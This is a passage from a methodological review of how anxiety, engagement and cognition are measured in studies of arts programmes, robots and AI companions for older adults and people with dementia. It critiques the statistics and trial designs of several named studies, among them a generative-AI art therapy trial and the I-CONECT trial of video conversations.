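The Geriatric Anxiety Inventory (GAI) was written for older people, who agree or disagree with each statement. *Testing Factor Structure and Measurement Invariance Across Gender* recommends this format for people with mild cognitive impairment because it is easy to use. The disadvantage is that someone who worries half as much as before may still agree that she worries. Landreville, Champagne and Gosselin (2020), in *A Systematic Review of the Psychometric Properties of the Geriatric Anxiety Inventory*,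 found adequate reliability across 31 studies, but judged that most of the studies used poor methods to assess it.

People can reach the cut-off on an anxiety scale without having an anxiety disorder. *Measuring anxiety in later life with the Geriatric Anxiety Inventory* (Pachana and Byrne, 2009) reports that 73% of older patients with an anxiety disorder scored 9 or more on the GAI, as did 20% of those without one. If 10 of 100 volunteers for a companion trial had a disorder, about 7 of them would score 9 or more, but so would 18 of the other 90. Most people who reached the cut-off would therefore have no disorder, and a trial that counted how many later fell below it could not show how many had recovered from one.

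For people with dementia, researchers often use RAID, which does not require the person to complete a form. In *Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for anxiety in people with dementia*, the protocol for a randomised trial, a researcher interviews both the person and a carer. In the nursing homes described in *Trajectories of quality of life and their association with anxiety*, raters combined observation, medical records and a short interview, and used a cut-off of 12 instead of 11. The same RAID score may therefore be based on different information in different studies.

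### Breathlessness, low mood and low starting scores

Many physical symptoms of anxiety are also symptoms of illness or side effects of medication. According to *Remini-Sing*, a feasibility study of group singing, RAID covers palpitations, dry mouth, shortness of breath, disturbed sleep and irritability. Each item scores from 0 to 3. A woman with heart failure might score 3 for breathlessness, 3 for poor sleep, 2 for palpitations, 2 for a dry mouth and 1 for irritability. Her total of 11 would reach the cut-off even if she worried about nothing. A careful rater can discount symptoms with an obvious physical cause, but often cannot tell whether a racing heart is due to fear or disease.

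In a randomised trial, illness should inflate scores about equally in both groups, so it does not by itself create a false benefit. But it adds noise and may bring in participants who are ill rather than anxious. An intervention can also lower the score by treating physical illness. If a companion reminds our patient to take her heart medication and she breathes more easily, her RAID score will fall even if its conversation never reassured her.

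The GAI is less vulnerable to this problem. *The Iranian version of geriatric anxiety inventory (GAI-P)* classifies only four of the GAI's 20 statements as somatic (about the body), so these can add at most 4 points. Separating anxiety from depression is harder. The same paper cites correlations of 0.65 to 0.79 between the GAI and measures of depression, so a companion that lifts someone's mood might also lower her anxiety score.

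Many participants also start with little anxiety, so their scores have little room to fall. In the danceSing Care trial, the average HADS anxiety score at the start was 6, below the usual cut-off. Someone who scores 2 can improve by at most 2 points but worsen by up to 19. Low scores also complicate standardised effect sizes. If everyone starts with a similar, low score, the standard deviation may be only 2 points, and a fall of 1.5 points becomes an effect of 0.75. In a more varied group with a standard deviation of 5, the same fall would be an effect of 0.3.

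### A large average effect with a misprint

The most favourable evidence on the arts comes from Quinn, Millard and Jones (2025), in *Group arts interventions for depression and anxiety among older adults*. They pooled ten controlled studies of anxiety, with 949 participants, and found an effect of 0.76 standard deviations in favour of the arts groups. They excluded people with dementia, and left out measures of trait anxiety because an arts programme is unlikely to change a stable part of someone's personality.

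How much the studies agreed is hard to tell from the main results, which give I² as 0.85%. I² is the percentage of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies instead of chance, so 0.85% would mean almost perfect agreement. Elsewhere in the paper, Quinn and colleagues give 85.24%. Their other figures show which is right. Q is a measure of the total variation between results, and its degrees of freedom are the number of studies minus one:

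I² = (Q − degrees of freedom) ÷ Q = (60.98 − 9) ÷ 60.98 ≈ 0.85, or 85%

The studies therefore disagreed a great deal. The printed confidence interval, 0.37 to 1.52, also seems to contain an error, because it is not symmetrical around 0.76. An upper limit of 1.15 would make it so, and the paper's prediction interval supports this correction. A prediction interval estimates where the true effect would fall in a new but comparable setting, and here it runs from −0.61 to 2.13. One can reproduce it from a standard error of 0.20, which is what an upper limit of 1.15 implies, and a standard deviation of 0.56 between the true effects:

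0.76 ± 2.31 × √(0.56² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.76 ± 1.37

(The paper gives 0.56 as the variance and 0.31 as the standard deviation, but these must be the wrong way round, because 0.56² is 0.31.)

The average benefit remains after these corrections, but it is a poor predictor of any particular programme's effect. If true effects follow a bell curve, anxiety would rise relative to the comparison group in about 9% of settings. The prediction interval describes how average effects vary between groups of people, not how individuals within a group respond, so it cannot support Quinn and colleagues' claim that the vast majority of participants would benefit.

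Much of the disagreement comes from one large study, in which people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease sang to improve their lung health. Before Quinn and colleagues added it, I² was 52% and the prediction interval ran from 0.16 to 1.62, entirely on the side of benefit. They suggest that the participants' poor health may explain the difference, which is plausible because breathlessness and anxiety are hard to tell apart in lung disease. Dropping the study for that reason would be wrong, and they kept it.

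Average anxiety was already in the normal range at the start of five of the ten studies. In all ten, participants rated their own anxiety and knew whether they had joined an arts group. When Quinn and colleagues removed two non-randomised studies that included people with MCI, the effect fell only slightly, to 0.63 (0.22 to 1.05). Group arts probably reduce older people's anxiety on average. But every programme took place in a group, so the finding is weak evidence about how talking to a machine alone affects anxiety.

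### Digital art and technology for dementia

In Windle's hospital study, anxiety fell after traditional art but not detectably after digital art. Low starting scores cannot explain this difference, because patients averaged about 50 on the six-question state version of the STAI, well above the boundary of 30 between low and moderate anxiety. After adjustment for starting scores and other differences, the traditional art group ended 6.9 points below the group with no art and 5.3 points below the digital group. Researchers multiply the short form's total by 3.33 to match the full scale, so 6.9 points is equivalent to about two of the six answers improving by one step.

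The digital art programme required patients to navigate menus and use several gestures, and observers rated their attitude to the activity as much less positive than that of patients using traditional materials. Patients may have found the art calming but not the tablet. An AI companion with a confusing interface could have the same problem, at least at first. But patients were not randomly assigned, so the two art groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

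Larger analyses of technology for people with dementia are inconclusive. A meta-analysis of 16 trials estimated that anxiety improved by 0.54 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from an improvement of 1.27 to a worsening of 0.19. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* cites this meta-analysis as finding no benefit, but the trials only failed to show one and did not rule out a large benefit.

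*Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a significant reduction in anxiety of 1.93 points (0.72 to 3.13), based on only two trials with 102 participants. At least one of the trials tested the robotic seal PARO. The scale was apparently RAID, on which 1.93 points is about the same as two of the 18 ratings each changing by one step. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* includes one of these trials but combines its RAID scores with other trials' measures of agitation and other symptoms, so its significant pooled result can't show whether robots relieve anxiety.

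Other interventions have produced clearer results. *Effectiveness of non-pharmacological interventions for older adults with dementia* (Saito, Shimizu and Yao) found small improvements in anxiety across non-drug interventions, and the generative-AI art therapy trial reported lower anxiety among people with mild cognitive impairment. Online cognitive behavioural therapy has moderately to strongly reduced anxiety in older people who sought treatment for it, so the scales can detect change when participants start out anxious and the treatment addresses their anxiety.

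### The single companion study

Of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed, one measured anxiety. Chou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Friendly Chatbot to Mitigate the Psychological Stress of Older Adults*, gave a chatbot to 35 psychiatric outpatients in Taiwan for at least four weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic. All had a depressive or anxiety disorder with fairly stable symptoms. The chatbot was hardly an AI companion, since it did not hold open-ended conversations. It sent daily messages, and users pressed buttons to report their mood, sleep and activities. It also offered exercise videos and advice on sleep and food.

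Satake and colleagues report that anxiety improved by 0.23 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.56, and describe the result as non-significant. But an interval entirely above zero would make it significant. The lower bound is probably missing a minus sign, because an interval from −0.10 to 0.56 would be centered on 0.23.

In the original study, the average HADS anxiety score among the 15 participants aged 65 or over fell from 4.3 to 3.7, which was not a significant change (P = 0.32). Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two measurements, as Satake and colleagues did, gives a standardised change of about 0.24, close to their figure. Across all 35 participants, the average score improved by only 0.3 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

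Even the corrected interval looks too narrow. The standard error of a small standardised change is roughly 1 ÷ √n, which is 0.26 for 15 people and 0.17 for 35. The published interval extends 0.33 on either side of the estimate, which is about 1.96 × 0.17. Satake and colleagues seem to have calculated the interval for the 15 older participants using the full sample size of 35. With 15 people, the interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.74, which is compatible with anything from a modest worsening to a large improvement.

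The older participants started with little anxiety. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if their average score fell by at least about 1.8 points, or more than 40%. But low starting scores cannot fully explain why the study detected no change in anxiety, because the 20 participants under 65 started at 7.8 and also finished there. Loneliness in the older group did fall, by 4 points on the UCLA scale. Because Chou and colleagues had no comparison group, they could not tell whether the chatbot caused that drop or whether anxiety would have risen without the chatbot.

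Anxiety fell in the two newer voice-companion studies that Zhang and Qin describe, but neither study appears to have had a comparison group, so the results are weak evidence that the companions reduced anxiety.

### Calm, relief and reassurance

An hour of calm is worth having, particularly on a hospital ward, but a score taken soon after a session, like Windle's, cannot show whether patients were less anxious the next morning. Someone could feel calmer after every session and still have the same GAI score month after month. For example, *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* reports that anxiety fell in an early trial of a video relaxation course for anxious older people, but that later trials found no significant effect at follow-up or in comparison with education about anxiety.

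A companion might relieve anxiety in the short term while helping to prolong it. Suppose a woman feels her heart flutter at two in the morning and asks her companion whether she is dying. It tells her that palpitations are common and usually harmless. She feels better, but the relief makes her more likely to ask the next time, and she gets less practice at letting the worry pass by itself. Therapists who treat health anxiety often discourage repeated reassurance-seeking for this reason. A companion can answer the question every night, whereas a friend might tire of it or suggest that she see a doctor.

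This is only a hypothesis for AI companions. Chou and colleagues recorded how often people used their chatbot, but not whether they sought reassurance from it. A companion could also have the opposite effect if it encouraged the woman to wait ten minutes before asking again, or if its company at night left her with less to fear. A patient reply may simply be kind when someone with dementia repeats a question because she has forgotten the answer.

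Researchers could test whether reassurance maintains anxiety by measuring state anxiety before and after conversations, asking each month about symptoms over the past week, and counting how often users ask for reassurance. If it does, users should feel calmer after each conversation but ask for reassurance more often as the months pass, and their monthly symptom scores should improve less than those of a comparison group. Researchers who measured only how people felt after a conversation would count the same companion as a success.

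## Cognitive tests and measures of engagement

A woman who asks her AI companion for reassurance every night would look like an enthusiastic user in the maker's records, but those records cannot show whether she enjoys the conversations or whether they exercise her mind. Researchers use "engagement" to mean frequent use, enjoyment or mental effort. The distinction matters because people often assume that an engaging companion will also be good for memory and thinking.

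### Three things called engagement

Engagement can mean using the device, which software records as minutes, sessions or conversational turns (single contributions to a conversation). It can also mean attention and pleasure during a session, which an observer judges from the person's gaze, face and speech. A third meaning is mental effort that might benefit cognition, which nobody can observe directly.

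A man who dozes in his armchair while his companion chats to him is using it without attention or effort. A woman who laughs at her companion's joke every morning and then switches it off enjoys two minutes of easy listening. Her neighbour, who spends 20 minutes trying to explain his old job to a companion that keeps mishearing him, puts in a lot of effort and hates it.

Long conversations are the most striking evidence of engagement with language models. Chan, Ng and Liu (2026) reviewed 40 studies in *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*. In one, ten residents of long-term care used a system before and after it was upgraded to the language model GPT-3.5. The average session grew from 2 minutes 48 seconds to 53 minutes 50 seconds, and six of the ten residents asked for more. The residents were willing to talk to the system, but as Chan and colleagues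 point out, that does not show any benefit to their cognition. Nor do long conversations show that a system understood people. In another study in the review, conversations with a pair of robots lasted almost 13 minutes on average, although the robots made 78 recognition errors for every 100 words spoken (a word error rate of 78%).

Mental effort is the hardest of the three to measure. One trial in the review used light sensors on the scalp to track blood flow in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and attention. Blood flow was similar whether a robot or a person led the training. This suggests similar effort, but the trial had a high risk of bias, and effort during training does not guarantee better memory later. In structured exercises, researchers can also use accuracy and speed to judge whether a task is too easy. Conversation has no right answers, so they rely on indirect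 signs such as the complexity of a person's sentences.

### What makes a usage log rise

Suppose a companion greets its owner four times a day and she replies to two of the greetings. After a software update, it greets her 12 times a day and she replies to four. Her daily conversations have doubled, although she now ignores two-thirds of the greetings instead of half. A log of who started each conversation and which greetings she ignored would show the lower reply rate, which can't be seen in total minutes or turns.

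Use can also rise because a user's life has got worse. A woman whose sister goes into hospital may talk to the companion for twice as long because she has nobody else to call. Anyone who treated minutes of use as a measure of success would count that increase as an improvement. Misunderstandings can add minutes too, because a user who has to repeat every question talks for longer than one the system understands the first time.

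Chan and colleagues describe a trial of a chatbot app with 123 rural older adults at risk of dementia, in which those who used the app more showed greater cognitive improvement. As in the smart-speaker study, the cause could run the other way, since people whose memory was holding up may have found the app easier to keep using. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to different amounts of use, as drug trials do with doses.

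Human prompting can inflate engagement in the same way. *Use of a Therapeutic, Socially Assistive Pet Robot (PARO) in Improving Mood*, the protocol for a trial of the robotic seal, has researchers film each session and chart the participant's expression, gaze and interactions minute by minute. They also record how long staff spend encouraging the participant. Without that record, engagement prompted by staff could be attributed to the robot.

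### Watching people with dementia take part

Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to say whether she enjoyed a session, so researchers usually watch her. Sakalidis, Ackah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing engagement in people living with dementia*, found 21 measures of engagement, 19 of them observational. Most were designed for a particular setting or activity.

According to *Understanding Engagement in Dementia Through Behavior*, the most widely used measure of engagement in gerontology is the Observational Measurement of Engagement. An observer notes whether the person accepts or refuses an object or activity, times how long they stay involved, and rates their attention and their attitude towards it. The Menorah Park Engagement Scale instead sorts behaviour into categories: constructive engagement (talking or moving in response to the activity), passive engagement (watching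 or listening), self-engagement (such as wringing one's hands) and non-engagement (such as staring into space).

Engagement scoring can be coarse. In the randomised trial *Effects of a culturally adapted group based Montessori based activities on engagement*, observers watched each person for ten minutes at the beginning, middle and end of a session. They gave the top score of 2 to any type of engagement that filled at least half of the observed time, so someone who took part for five minutes out of ten scored the same as someone who took part for all ten.

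Two observers may also disagree about what they see. Researchers often measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers each rate 85 of 100 minutes as engaged, and give the same rating in 80 of them. Their agreement is 80%, but ratings assigned at random in the same proportions would agree about 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Kappa is therefore only (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ 0.255, or about 0.22. This problem is common in dementia research because some behaviours, particularly negative ones, are rare.

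*Assessing Momentary Well-Being in People Living With Dementia* (Madsø, Flo-Groeneboom and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 observational instruments. Eight met the review's standard of a kappa or similar statistic of at least 0.70. Seven of the 22 measured engagement, and three of those seven met the standard, including the Observational Measurement of Engagement.

Training makes a difference. Observers with extensive training on one wellbeing scale met the standard, while others with 30 minutes of training did not. McDermott, Orgeta and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Psychometric Evaluation of Music in Dementia Assessment Scales (MIDAS)*, found high agreement between music therapists but low agreement between care home staff. Madsø and colleagues note that the therapists rated five minutes and the staff rated a whole day, so the staff may not have been worse observers.

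Even perfect agreement between observers would not show that they had judged someone's inner state correctly. People with apathy, a common symptom of dementia, show less emotion on their faces and may enjoy a conversation without showing it. Scores on several of the instruments also fall as dementia gets worse, possibly because the instruments rely on speech. If a companion user's score drops over a year, the cause may be a loss of interest in the companion or a decline in her ability to speak.

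Madsø and colleagues found no adequate evidence that any of the 22 instruments measures real change over time, and no study that had established the smallest change that matters. Many of the instruments had detected statistically significant differences in trials, which is encouraging. But when a trial shows no difference, researchers cannot tell whether the activity had no effect or the instrument missed it.

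### The MoCA and the MMSE

Research on cognition in these groups relies mainly on two short tests. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) takes about ten minutes and is scored out of 30. An examiner asks the person to draw a clock, name animals, repeat sentences, say what two objects have in common, give the date and recall five words heard a few minutes earlier. People with 12 or fewer years of education usually get an extra point. A score below 26 suggests impairment but is not enough to diagnose it.

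The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is an older 30-point test with easier questions and more weight on knowing the date and place. People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) often score near the top, which leaves little room to detect improvement, so the MMSE is more useful in dementia. A 3-point gain on one test is not equivalent to a 3-point gain on the other.

As with loneliness scales, small changes in one person's score are hard to distinguish from measurement error. If MoCA scores have a standard deviation of 3 and a reliability of 0.85, the smallest detectable change is about 3.2 points.

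People tend to do better the second time they take a test, which is known as a practice effect. They may remember some of the items or feel less nervous. In *Effects of a digital visual art learning intervention in healthy older adults*, Uno, Browne and colleagues (2025) gave a word-list test before and after six months of digital art lessons. Scores rose by 4.2 points, from 46.1 to 50.4, among people who took the lessons and by 4.7 points among those who did not, so the gains were probably due to practice rather than the lessons.

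Alternate forms of a test, of which the MoCA has several, reduce practice effects by using different words and pictures each time. This prevents people from scoring higher by remembering particular answers, but familiarity with the kind of task can still help them. The forms must also be equally difficult, or everyone will appear to improve or decline when the examiner switches forms. A comparison group that takes the same forms in the same order controls for both familiarity and differences in difficulty, provided that the intervention does not give participants practice for the test.

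An AI companion could easily raise its owner's score on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) without improving her memory. Six of the test's 30 points are for orientation, which includes knowing the day, date and place. If the companion says "Good morning, it's Tuesday the fourth of May" at breakfast, she may gain several points that afternoon. Knowing the date is useful, but researchers should report orientation separately so that readers can see where a gain came from.

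Daily functioning can improve without a better cognitive test score, and the reverse is also true. Someone who recalls four words instead of three on a test may still leave the stove on. A companion that reminds its owner to take her tablets may help her live at home for longer even as her MoCA score continues to fall. Researchers therefore have to measure daily functioning directly, for example by asking a relative whether she can still manage her money or by counting missed doses.

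### A large gain in an art therapy trial

Zhuo, Wang and Zhuo (2026) report an unusually large cognitive gain in *Generative artificial intelligence–assisted visual art therapy improves cognition, anxiety, and depression*. They enrolled 80 people aged 60 or over in Enshi, China, all with MoCA scores below 26. Forty attended 12 weekly sessions of about 70 minutes, in groups of six to eight with a trained facilitator. The other 40 continued with ordinary community activities.

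In the sessions, participants described a scene aloud, such as a cat basking in an old courtyard, and an image generator produced several versions within seconds. They chose and edited the ones they liked, then discussed them with the group. The first three weeks were about memories, and later weeks were about moods, life stories and hopes.

The research assistant who gave the tests did not know which group each person was in. Seventy-two people completed the second assessment, one week after the programme ended, and 67 completed the third, three months after it ended. The table gives average scores. Higher scores are better on the MoCA and worse on the anxiety scale.

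| Measure | Time | Art group | Comparison group | Difference | Standardised difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCA (0–30) | Before | 21.31 | 21.44 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| | One week after | 25.89 | 22.06 | 3.83 | 1.36 |
| | Three months after | 25.12 | 21.83 | 3.29 | 1.08 |
| HADS anxiety (0–21) | Before | 9.67 | 9.42 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| | One week after | 6.81 | 8.97 | −2.16 | 0.73 |
| | Three months after | 7.12 | 9.03 | −1.91 | 0.63 |

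MoCA scores rose by 4.58 points in the art group and 0.62 in the comparison group, a difference of 3.96 points. The effect size (d) of 1.36 is the 3.83-point gap between the groups after the programme divided by the standard deviation of scores at that time, about 2.8. Zhuo and colleagues cite a pooled effect of about 0.48 from earlier research on art therapy and suggest that the AI may have amplified the benefit.

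Some of the figures are inconsistent. The paper's statistical model gives a gap of 4.61 points after the programme instead of 3.83, which is odd because all 72 people in the analysis had scores at that point. The changes in the seven parts of the MoCA also do not add up to the change in the total score.

| Part of the MoCA (points available) | Change, art group | Change, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
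| Visuospatial and executive (5) | 0.64 | −0.04 |
| Naming (3) | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Attention (6) | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Language (3) | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Abstraction (2) | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Delayed recall (5) | 0.81 | −0.25 |
| Orientation (6) | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Sum of the parts | 3.58 | 0.64 |
| Published change in total score | 4.58 | 0.62 |

The parts of the comparison group's score add up to its total, apart from rounding, but the art group's parts add up to exactly one point less than its total. The extra point for education cannot explain this, because people who qualify get it both times they are tested. A misprint in a single figure also seems unlikely, because the paper's significance tests agree with the published total and with each of the parts. If the parts are right, the between-group effect is 2.94 points instead of 3.96, about a quarter smaller but still large.

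Zhuo and colleagues predicted that describing scenes and choosing between images would mainly benefit language and executive function. They report robust gains in visuospatial and executive function, attention and delayed recall, but say that the gain in language was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They seem to have corrected twice, by multiplying the p-value by seven and also dividing the significance threshold by seven. Corrected once, the p-value for language rises from 0.004 to 0.028, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The same applies to abstraction, so the benefit was less selective than they suggest.

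A bigger weakness is that the researchers assigned people to groups by district. They gave the programme to the first three of the community's six administrative districts and used the other three for comparison. As in the Alexa trial that assigned whole facilities, differences between the places could explain the result. Randomly assigning so few districts would not have solved this. There are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six get the programme, so a test that treated districts as the units could not produce a two-sided p-value below 0.1.

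The paper also describes its comparison group in contradictory ways. In the methods, Zhuo and colleagues call community activities an active control that is "highly matched" for social contact, novelty and weekly time. In the limitations, they say that the study lacked an active comparison condition. The second description is more accurate, because people in the art group could attend all the usual activities and also had 14 hours of facilitated sessions. The comparison group had a monthly lecture, exercise and dancing, and a centre where they could play mahjong or read.

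Practice and regression to the mean probably don't explain much of the result, since both groups had low scores at the start and took the same test. Weekly company, repeated storytelling and better mood might explain much of it. Depression scores also fell in the art group, from 9.08 to 6.42, and people who are less depressed often concentrate better. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the AI's effect from that of the rest of the programme, and propose a randomised trial with a conventional art therapy group. A more basic problem with applying the result to AI companions is that people provided the company in this trial, while the AI drew the pictures.

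### Less encouraging results from other art programmes

Uno and colleagues ran a randomised trial that offered about twice as many hours of art. Participants were healthy beginners aged 65 to 74. The art group had 20 weekly lessons of 90 minutes on a drawing tablet, covering shading, colour and perspective, and finished by making a work of their own. Of the 85 people who consented, 72 completed the trial, 37 in the art group and 35 in the comparison group.

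None of the 16 cognitive scores improved significantly more in the art group than in the comparison group. The closest to significance was an 18-point test of frontal lobe function, on which the art group went from 15.95 to 16.78 and the comparison group from 16.14 to 16.20 (p = 0.06). Uno and colleagues describe this as a trend and suggest that digital art might enhance executive function. But with 16 scores, we would expect one or two to reach p < 0.1 by chance, and two other tests of executive function showed no clear change. Depression and life satisfaction did not improve either.

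When the researchers divided the art group by how much their drawing had improved, those who had improved less gained more on the word-list memory test. This may well be a chance finding, but it is a reason not to assume that visible progress in an activity will carry over to cognition.

These results make it less likely that creating images on a screen raises cognitive scores by itself. They do not contradict the results of Zhuo and colleagues, because healthy people have less room to improve and the lessons included little discussion or reminiscence.

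Stricter comparisons have also produced weaker results in dementia. Cochrane's *Inconclusive findings on the effects of art therapy for people with dementia* found only two randomised trials up to October 2017, with 88 participants, 60 of whom had results. One compared group art therapy with simple calculation exercises over 12 weeks, and the other compared it with recreational activities over 40 weeks. Neither found a clear difference in memory or most other outcomes. The reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality, so art therapy may still work. Because both comparison groups were also given activities, the trials removed some of the advantage that any organised activity has over ordinary life.

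### I-CONECT and regular conversation with people

The best evidence that conversation itself might help cognition comes from I-CONECT, an American trial led by Hiroko Dodge. Her team had already run a six-week trial of daily video chats, in which language-based executive function improved compared with a group that had no chats (Dodge, Kaye and colleagues, 2019, *I-CONECT*). I-CONECT then tested the idea for a year in socially isolated people aged 75 or over, with either normal cognition or MCI.

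The researchers randomly assigned 186 people, 100 of them with MCI, to two groups. One group had 30-minute video conversations four times a week for six months, then twice a week for another six. Trained interviewers started each conversation with a daily theme and pictures, then let it develop. Both groups had a ten-minute telephone call every week to check on their health and social activities. The video group therefore had about 52 more hours of conversation in the first six months.

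The main result, the MoCA score at six months, favoured the video group by 1.75 points (p = 0.03, d = 0.73), but it comes from fewer than a third of the participants. When the pandemic began, the researchers had to test people by telephone, using a version of the MoCA without the visual tasks, and those scores are not comparable with scores from the full test. As Alzforum's *A Chat Every Other Day Keeps Dementia at Bay?* explains, they limited the main analysis to the 56 people who had already completed their six-month test in person.

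It is not entirely clear which participants the 1.75-point figure describes. The abstract of *Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Randomized Controlled Clinical Trial (I-CONECT) Among Socially Isolated Adults* gives it for the whole video group. Alzforum, reporting on a conference presentation, gives it for the 31 people with MCI and adds that those with normal cognition did not benefit. A trial with 56 people in two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.75 standard deviations or more. With 31 people, it would need to be about 1. As in the Tokyo robot trial, the true effect may well be smaller than the published one.

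The secondary results offer some support. At six months, people with normal cognition in the video group did 2.56 points better on a test of naming as many items in a category as possible. At 12 months, those with MCI did 2.19 points better at retelling a story immediately after hearing it. But the six-month advantage had disappeared by 12 months, other tests showed no difference, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Brain scans suggested stronger connections in a network involved in attention, but only 15 people had usable scans at both times.

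Dodge compared the 1.75 points to the effect of ten years of ageing, but a difference in test scores does not mean that anybody lived as they had a decade earlier. The trial's records of daily life are more informative. Dodge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Internet‐Based Conversational Engagement Clinical Trial (I‐CONECT)*, used the weekly calls to track social activity. In the video group, people with MCI became more likely over time to contact friends than those in the control group, and time out of the house rose faster among people with normal cognition than among their control counterparts. Contact with family did not change. The paper also reports that the top 30% of responders delayed cognitive decline by at least six months, but this is weak evidence about the typical participant because the best responders in any trial will look impressive.

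*Impact of remote social interaction during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) describes a shorter trial, in which 196 older people in Boston and Chieti, Italy, had 20-minute calls with research staff three times a week for four weeks and no calls for another four, in random order. Neither cognitive nor psychological scores improved. This is evidence against a quick effect, but participants had four hours of conversation, compared with 52 in the longer trial. Only a quarter were at risk of social isolation, and almost all preferred the telephone to video.

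I-CONECT therefore suggests that frequent, stimulating conversation may improve cognition in isolated people with MCI, if it continues for months. It is much weaker evidence that an AI companion would do the same. The researchers changed interviewers every week to separate the effects of meeting people from the effects of forming close bonds (Dodge, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *The Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Trial (I-CONECT)*). Most AI companions instead offer one familiar personality that the user is supposed to grow attached to. Talking to a new person requires explaining who one is and what one used to do, which an old acquaintance already knows.

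People may also try harder for a human listener. Barry Greenberg, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued when the results came out that the benefit came from human interaction "with the full range of emotional expressions". Dodge, however, says in Massachusetts General Hospital's *Trials Reveal that Internet-Based Conversations Help Sustain Brain Function in Older Adults* (2024) that human contact is critical for emotional wellbeing but that chatbots might be as effective for cognitive stimulation. Wellbeing improved in both groups, which the hospital takes as a sign that a brief weekly call can lift mood. But no group went without calls, so wellbeing might have improved without them.

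### Chatbots modelled on the interviewers

Dodge has since worked on an AI version of the programme. In *AI-CONECT*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to follow the I-CONECT conversation protocol. They tested it on "virtual users", AI imitations of participants in the original trial. The virtual users contributed 23.5% of the words in a conversation with ordinary ChatGPT, and 48.9% when the researchers' instructions were used.

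Hong and colleagues treat a higher share of words from the user as a sign of engagement. The measure makes some sense, because an older person who listens to a chatbot for three-quarters of a conversation probably gets less practice at finding words than one who does half the talking. It may also distinguish a general assistant from a trained interviewer. But the test used virtual users, which cannot get bored, mishear a question or improve their memory, so it shows only that the chatbot can leave more room for a reply. *ChatWise* (2025) describes a similar chatbot, which its developers tested on transcripts from I-CONECT and on simulated users.

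Trials with real people have mostly used older technology. Chan and colleagues found eight randomised trials up to March 2026, none with a low risk of bias. The most favourable trial tested a social robot called PIO with 66 people who had mild-to-moderate dementia. Scores on a Korean version of the MMSE rose by 3.9 points in the robot group and hardly changed in the control group. There was no significant difference in depression. In another trial, memory training with a robot did no better than usual care. Chan and colleagues found no adequately powered randomised trial that compared a language-model system with usual care.

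One planned trial avoids several of the problems described above. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-supported just-in-time adaptive intervention delivered by a socially assistive robot*, plan to randomise 126 people with MCI to 24 weeks of cognitive training with a talking robot or on an ordinary computer. Both groups will have three sessions a week of equal length, covering the same mental skills, with a facilitator in the room. The researchers will keep attendance, time on task and requests for help separate from participants' own ratings of interest and effort, and will measure the MoCA again 12 weeks after the training ends. In July 2026 they had not begun to recruit.

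Yan and colleagues need 56 people per group to detect a difference of 1.6 MoCA points, and would need 142 per group to detect a difference of 1 point, before allowing for dropout. Even a clear success would show little about open-ended companionship, because fixed rules will choose each task and the language model will supply only the robot's encouraging words.

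## Who reports the outcome: participants, caregivers and observers

A woman with dementia may sing happily in the afternoon and have forgotten it by evening, so asking her then whether the singing helped would tell a researcher very little. De Nys and colleagues avoided this problem in the danceSing Care trial by including only residents who could understand the questionnaires, but that excluded many care home residents. Researchers who want to include them often ask a caregiver or staff member instead. These proxies are usually present, because most arts activities for people with dementia need a helper, and they can remember what the person was like last month.

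### How far proxies and self-ratings disagree

A proxy can see that a man cried at breakfast, pushed away his lunch or asked four times where his wife was, but has to infer whether he is lonely. The same behaviour can go with quite different feelings. A woman who sits by the window all afternoon may be lonely, or she may be watching the birds. Proxies also see only part of the day, so a care worker who goes home at six may know little about the evenings.

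Most research on disagreement between self-ratings and proxy ratings concerns quality of life. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which people with dementia and their proxies completed the same questionnaire, most often the QOL-AD, which has 13 questions, each scored from 1 to 4. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease (QoL-AD)* gives QOL-AD scores for 1,330 people in Europe. *The validity of proxy-based data on loneliness in suicide research* (Niu, Jia and colleagues, 2018) compared self-ratings and proxy ratings of loneliness for 242 older people in rural China, the living comparison group in a study of suicide.

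| Questionnaire | Evidence | Self-rating | Proxy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| QOL-AD (higher is better) | 67 studies | 34.7 | 30.4 |
| QOL-AD (higher is better) | 1,330 people in Europe | 33.2 | 29.8 |
| DEMQOL (higher is better) | 10 studies | 92.2 | 94.3 |
| Six-item UCLA (higher is lonelier) | 242 people in rural China | 9.8 | 11.0 |

On the QOL-AD, proxies rated the quality of life of people with dementia about 4 points lower than the people did themselves, equivalent to answering one step lower on four of the 13 questions. Proxies also gave lower ratings on the DEMQOL, another dementia questionnaire, as they usually do. Their answers averaged 3.0 out of 4 per question, compared with 3.3 for people with dementia. Proxies' total scores were higher only because their version has 31 questions and the version for people with dementia has 28.

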